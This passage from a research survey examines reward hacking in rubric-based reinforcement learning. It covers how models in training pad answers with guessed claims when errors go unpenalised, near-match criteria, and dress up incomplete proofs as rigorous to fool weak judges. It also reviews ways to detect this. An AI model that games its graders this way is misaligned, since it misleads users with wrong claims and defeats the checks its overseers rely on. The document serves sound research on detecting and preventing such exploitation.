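The model that planted the errors in that study never saw the criteria, so the errors were unrelated to the rubrics. In training, however, errors can accumulate wherever the criteria don't penalise them.

With an answer key, one profitable strategy is to state as many plausible facts as possible. Suppose an extra claim has probability p of meeting another criterion, worth w points. It has probability e of being wrong, the judge penalises a wrong claim with probability d, and the penalty is L points. Adding the claim raises the expected score if:

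p × w > e × d × L

A key with no criterion about the error has d = 0, so adding a claim never lowers the score and sometimes raises it. An open criterion about accuracy makes d positive, but guessing may still raise the expected score. For example, if p is 5%, w is 3, e is 20%, L is 5 and the judge catches only 10% of errors, the expected gain is 0.15 points and the expected loss is 0.10. With these values, guessing lowers the expected score only if the judge catches more than 15% of errors.

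The medical training run with a strong judge fits this account. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders with the rubric and graders without it preferred opposite models. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding something or being correct, down from 51.6%. Its responses grew to 2.8 times their original length and contained more incorrect claims. On a seven-point scale, graders without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

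Some of the gap is due to the instructions to those graders, which were to score a response listing many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. A grader who valued coverage more might have scored the trained model higher, but the rise in incorrect claims would still be a problem.

A model can also exploit a key by nearly matching it. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 criteria that a training judge credited and three frontier models rejected. In 36% of them, the response met only part of the criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, the judge inferred something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Rubric writers can prevent some of these mistakes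 by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

Common methods of detecting exploitation don't catch errors that the rubric doesn't cover. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge and counts the criteria that only the training judge credits. This reveals when a model has learned to exploit a weak judge, but both judges apply the same criteria, so neither has to penalise a wrong dose that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning sign that needs no second judge. It measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric. It identified the best stopping point to within 100 training steps, but an answer written to fit the rubric shares the rubric's omissions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training.

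### Training against an open standard

An open criterion lets a judge penalise any error it detects, so a model can't reliably exploit one by stating listed facts amid errors. The model has to produce errors the judge misses, for example by sounding rigorous. Asked to prove that the first n odd numbers sum to n², it could check the first four cases and write that the pattern clearly continues. A weak judge might accept this under the criterion "Every step follows". A criterion requiring a step from k to k + 1 would make the gap harder to miss.

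If the answer key omits an error, a stronger judge that follows the rubric will still miss it, so the rubric's author has to add a criterion. A stronger judge may be enough when an open criterion fails because the current judge can't recognise an error. However, training can push a model towards errors the current judge can't recognise, and towards exploiting judge biases that have nothing to do with the subject.

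Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment for studying such biases. They give the judge a known bias, then track when the model in training discovers it and how far the model exploits it. An open criterion probably leaves more room for a bias to affect the verdict than one that checks for a single stated fact, though this design doesn't by itself compare the two.

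Judges already overrate weak proofs under a general standard, and a model can learn to exploit such a standard. In the clearest case, Tan and colleagues' model learned to solve a tidy but unrelated exercise. That judge also had a reference solution, so the case mainly shows that including a reference solution in the judge's prompt can't protect a reward if the judge fails to use it.

### Rubrics for copying a stronger model

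Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, report very little exploitation in a different setting, black-box distillation. This method trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" when the developer can read the teacher's answers but not its internal probabilities. For each problem, GPT-5.2 compared four of its own answers with eight from the 4-billion-parameter student and wrote 4 to 12 weighted criteria. It then graded the student's answers against these criteria without knowing which model had written them.

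Hong and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of the student's responses used formatting tricks or keyword stuffing to score well without being substantively correct. Most of these appeared early in training. They attribute the low rate to a heavily weighted criterion, included in every rubric, that checks whether the final answer is correct. This limits how high a superficial response can score.

Their published instructions and example don't quite support this explanation. The instructions forbid criteria that require a match with the teacher's final answer. They call for a heavily weighted criterion that the response answers the question in the required form, and a wrong answer can meet that criterion too.

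The example asks when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is a multiple of 2024. It never is, because n³ + 3n² + 2n equals n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even. Adding 1 gives an odd number, and every multiple of 2024 is even. The rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Partly correct response | Fabricated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an explicit final answer | 5 | Met | Met |
| Sees that odd and even conflict, so there is no solution | 5 | Not met | Not met |
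| Factorises the expression correctly | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Argues coherently, step by step | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Invents no numbers and guesses no answer | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 17/22 = 0.77 | 5/22 = 0.23 |

The fabricated response guessed 337 and still earned the five points for giving a final answer. Only the criterion about odd and even numbers contains the right answer. It is also worth five points, so a response that fails it can still score up to 0.77. In general, if the criterion for a correct answer has weight w and the weights total W, a wrong response can earn at most (W − w)/W. To keep wrong answers below one half, that criterion would need more than half of the total weight.

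The low rate of exploitation probably had other causes too. GPT-5.2 was a much stronger judge than the cheap models in most of these experiments, and it rewrote the criteria as the student changed. A response also had to beat the student's other attempts at the same problem, and the fabricated one scored far below the partly correct one. The strongest evidence that the reward worked is the rise in the student's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with checkable answers, from 24.2% to 65.0%.

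### Comparing the two forms as rewards

Hong and colleagues also trained the student with other rewards, which is the closest thing to a comparison between the two forms. The table gives the student's accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One overall score from GPT-5.2, with no rubric | 62.5% |
| Rubric written from the problem alone | 60.8% |
| Rubric written from the problem and the teacher's answers | 61.4% |
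| Rubric written from the problem and the student's answers | 62.3% |
| Full method, with four teacher answers | 65.0% |
| Full method, with one teacher answer | 47.1% |

Showing the rubric writer the teacher's answers made almost no difference unless the writer also saw the student's. The competition has only 30 problems, so the top five results are too close to rank with confidence, though the last result is noticeably different from them. Hong and colleagues suggest that criteria drawn from a single solution copy its particular choices, and that using several solutions shows what valid approaches have in common.

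However, the rows don't correspond to answer keys and open criteria. GPT-5.2 could solve many of the problems, so a rubric it wrote from the problem alone could still contain expected steps. The ban on matching the teacher's final answer also kept the other rubrics from being full answer keys. GPT-5.2 was the judge throughout, so the results don't show which reward would suit a weak judge.

None of these 2026 experiments trains one model on answer keys and a matched model on open criteria, using the same tasks and judge. Such a comparison would need a final grader that uses neither rubric, since each model would have learned to satisfy its own. It would also need to count false statements separately from omissions, because an overall score might not show that a model had learned to say more and get more of it wrong.
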